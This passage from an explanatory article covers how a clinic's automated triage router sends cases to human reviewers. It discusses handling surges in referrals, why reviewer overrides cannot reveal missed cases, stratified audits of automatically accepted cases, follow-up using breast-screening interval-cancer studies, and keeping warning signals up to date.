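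Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. They worked in smaller outages but failed when one cause triggered many of them at once. A hypothetical clinic with ten reviewers who each spend five minutes on a case can handle 120 cases an hour. If referrals rise from 100 to 200 an hour, the backlog grows by 80 cases an hour, and after three hours a new case waits two hours. A rule that refers every patient with a missing blood result could cause such a surge if the laboratory's computer system fails.

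Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. Waymo can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. A clinic needs a similar alert on its queue and a way to tell the router about a known fault.

The clinic also has to decide what happens when nobody reviews a case in time. Waymo's cars stayed where they were, which avoided a dangerous crossing but blocked traffic. Waiting is dangerous for an emergency patient, so the clinic could send cautious advice automatically after a set time. During a surge, reviewers can postpone the low-confidence cases that no edge signal has flagged.

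### Why overrides cannot reveal the router's misses

Reviewers often mark referrals as unnecessary. These overrides show how many false alarms a signal raises, but they contain no information about the cases the router did not refer. In the stream, reviewers could correctly mark 450 of the edge signal's 522 extra referrals as unnecessary, and that number would be the same whether the router had let through 18 look-alike cases or 180. For the same reason, the 17.8% of TRACE's flags that nurses marked as unnecessary cannot show how many emergencies TRACE missed.

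Training the router on overrides alone can make matters worse, because overrides only provide evidence for referring fewer cases. A team therefore also needs evidence from the cases that the system handled automatically.

### Auditing automatically handled cases

The simplest audit is to have experts review a random sample of accepted cases without seeing the model's answers. With the threshold alone, 90 of the 9,090 accepted cases are look-alikes, so a sample of 500 contains about five. With the combined router, 18 of the 8,568 accepted cases are look-alikes, so a sample of 500 contains about one, and the number found keeps falling as the router improves.

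About one in three such samples would contain no look-alike cases. The true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 51 missed cases, by the earlier formula for a clean result. The auditors may also miss some look-alike cases because they are so rare. If the auditors recognise 70% of the look-alike cases that the team seeds into the audit, the team should divide the number of unseeded ones they find by 0.7 to estimate how many the sample contains.

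Stratified sampling finds more misses with the same effort. The team divides the accepted cases into groups, samples more heavily from the suspicious ones, and corrects for the uneven sampling. In an invented example, 800 of the 8,568 accepted cases have a mild warning sign, such as a reading just inside a rule's limit or disagreement with a second model, and these 800 include 12 of the 18 missed look-alikes.

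1. Choose 250 cases at random from the 800, and 250 from the other 7,768.
2. Give each miss a weight equal to the size of its group divided by the number audited, which is 800/250 = 3.2 in the suspicious group and 7,768/250 ≈ 31 in the other.
3. Add up the weights. If the auditors find four misses in the suspicious group and none in the other, the estimate is 4 × 3.2 ≈ 13 missed cases.

Over many audits, these estimates would average 18. Without the weights, the team would treat the 500 as a random sample and estimate about 68 on average. The table compares three ways to divide the 500 reviews. "Typical error" is the standard deviation of the estimate.

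| Cases audited | Misses found, on average | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 1.1 | 17 |
| 250 suspicious, 250 others | 3.9 | 14 |
| 400 suspicious, 100 others | 6.1 | 22 |

The even split finds almost four times as many misses as random sampling and gives a slightly better estimate. Shifting more of the audit to suspicious cases finds still more misses, but a single miss among the 100 other audited cases would then add 78 to the estimate. The team still needs to audit cases that don't look suspicious, because they may include dangers that none of its warning signs mark. All three estimates are imprecise, so the team should combine several months of audits if the system and the mix of cases haven't changed much.

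### Following what happened afterwards

Later events can reveal missed cases that no auditor sampled. A clinic can check which patients went to hospital soon after an automatic reply, and a bank can check which accepted payments customers later reported as fraud.

Breast-screening programmes have long tracked interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival* gives rates of 8.4 to 21.1 per 10,000 screenings for programmes that screen every two years. At those rates, reviewers auditing screenings at random would need to check hundreds to find one interval cancer.

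Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues (1989), in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme*, re-examined the images for 158 interval cancers. Screening had missed 26% of them through technical or human error. Another 16% were invisible on X-rays even at diagnosis, and 58% showed no suspicious signs on the earlier image. A bad outcome therefore doesn't prove a miss, and a reviewer has to re-examine the information the system had at the time.

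Hindsight can distort that second look. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists had missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the person reviewing the old image knows about the later diagnosis. A clinic should mix these cases with routine ones and hide the outcomes from the reviewer. Follow-up also takes time and misses patients who went to another hospital or recovered by luck, so it should supplement the audit rather than replace it.

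### Keeping the signals up to date

The team should log every miss these methods find, along with its cause, because each cause needs a different remedy. To identify the cause, the team works down the table and records the first row that applies.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent | An expert who sees only the original record cannot see the danger | Add a question, a measurement or earlier readings |
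| Fact not extracted | The record contains the fact, but the extracted data do not | Extend the vocabulary or correct the extraction step |
| Rule absent | The system extracted the fact, but no rule applied | Write a rule or widen an existing one |
| Reviewer error | The router referred the case and the reviewer cleared it | Change the message or seed similar cases |

Reviewer errors need to be divided further by cause. *Radiological review of prior screening mammograms of screen-detected breast cancer* separates misperception, in which the radiologist does not see the lesion, from misinterpretation, in which the radiologist sees it but does not consider it suspicious. Similarly, a clearer message may help a nurse who overlooked a raised carbon dioxide reading, but one who noticed it and thought it harmless needs training in what it means during an asthma attack.

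The team should repeat its tests whenever the model, the prompt, the intake form or the measuring equipment changes. If the model extracts the facts that the rules use, an update can disable a rule that nobody has changed. The test set should include every case in the log and the routine case it resembles. It also needs new cases, because a team that keeps correcting the system against the same list will eventually pass the test without making other cases safer.

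Finally, the team should retire signals that produce only false alarms. These signals fill the queue with routine cases, which uses up review capacity and may make reviewers more likely to miss the dangerous ones. If an edge signal flagged 30% of clear cases instead of 5%, the share of look-alikes among its extra referrals would fall from 14% to under 3%.

A short run of false alarms is not enough evidence to retire a signal. Under the values used earlier, a missed emergency is 200 times as bad as a review, so a signal is worth keeping if at least one alert in 200 is correct. By the formula for clean results, the team would need 598 consecutive false alarms to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 200 is correct. It may never collect that many for a danger that appears a few times a year. The team can narrow the rule, or it can stop the rule from referring patients but keep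 recording when it would have fired. It can then follow up on those patients to see whether any came to harm.
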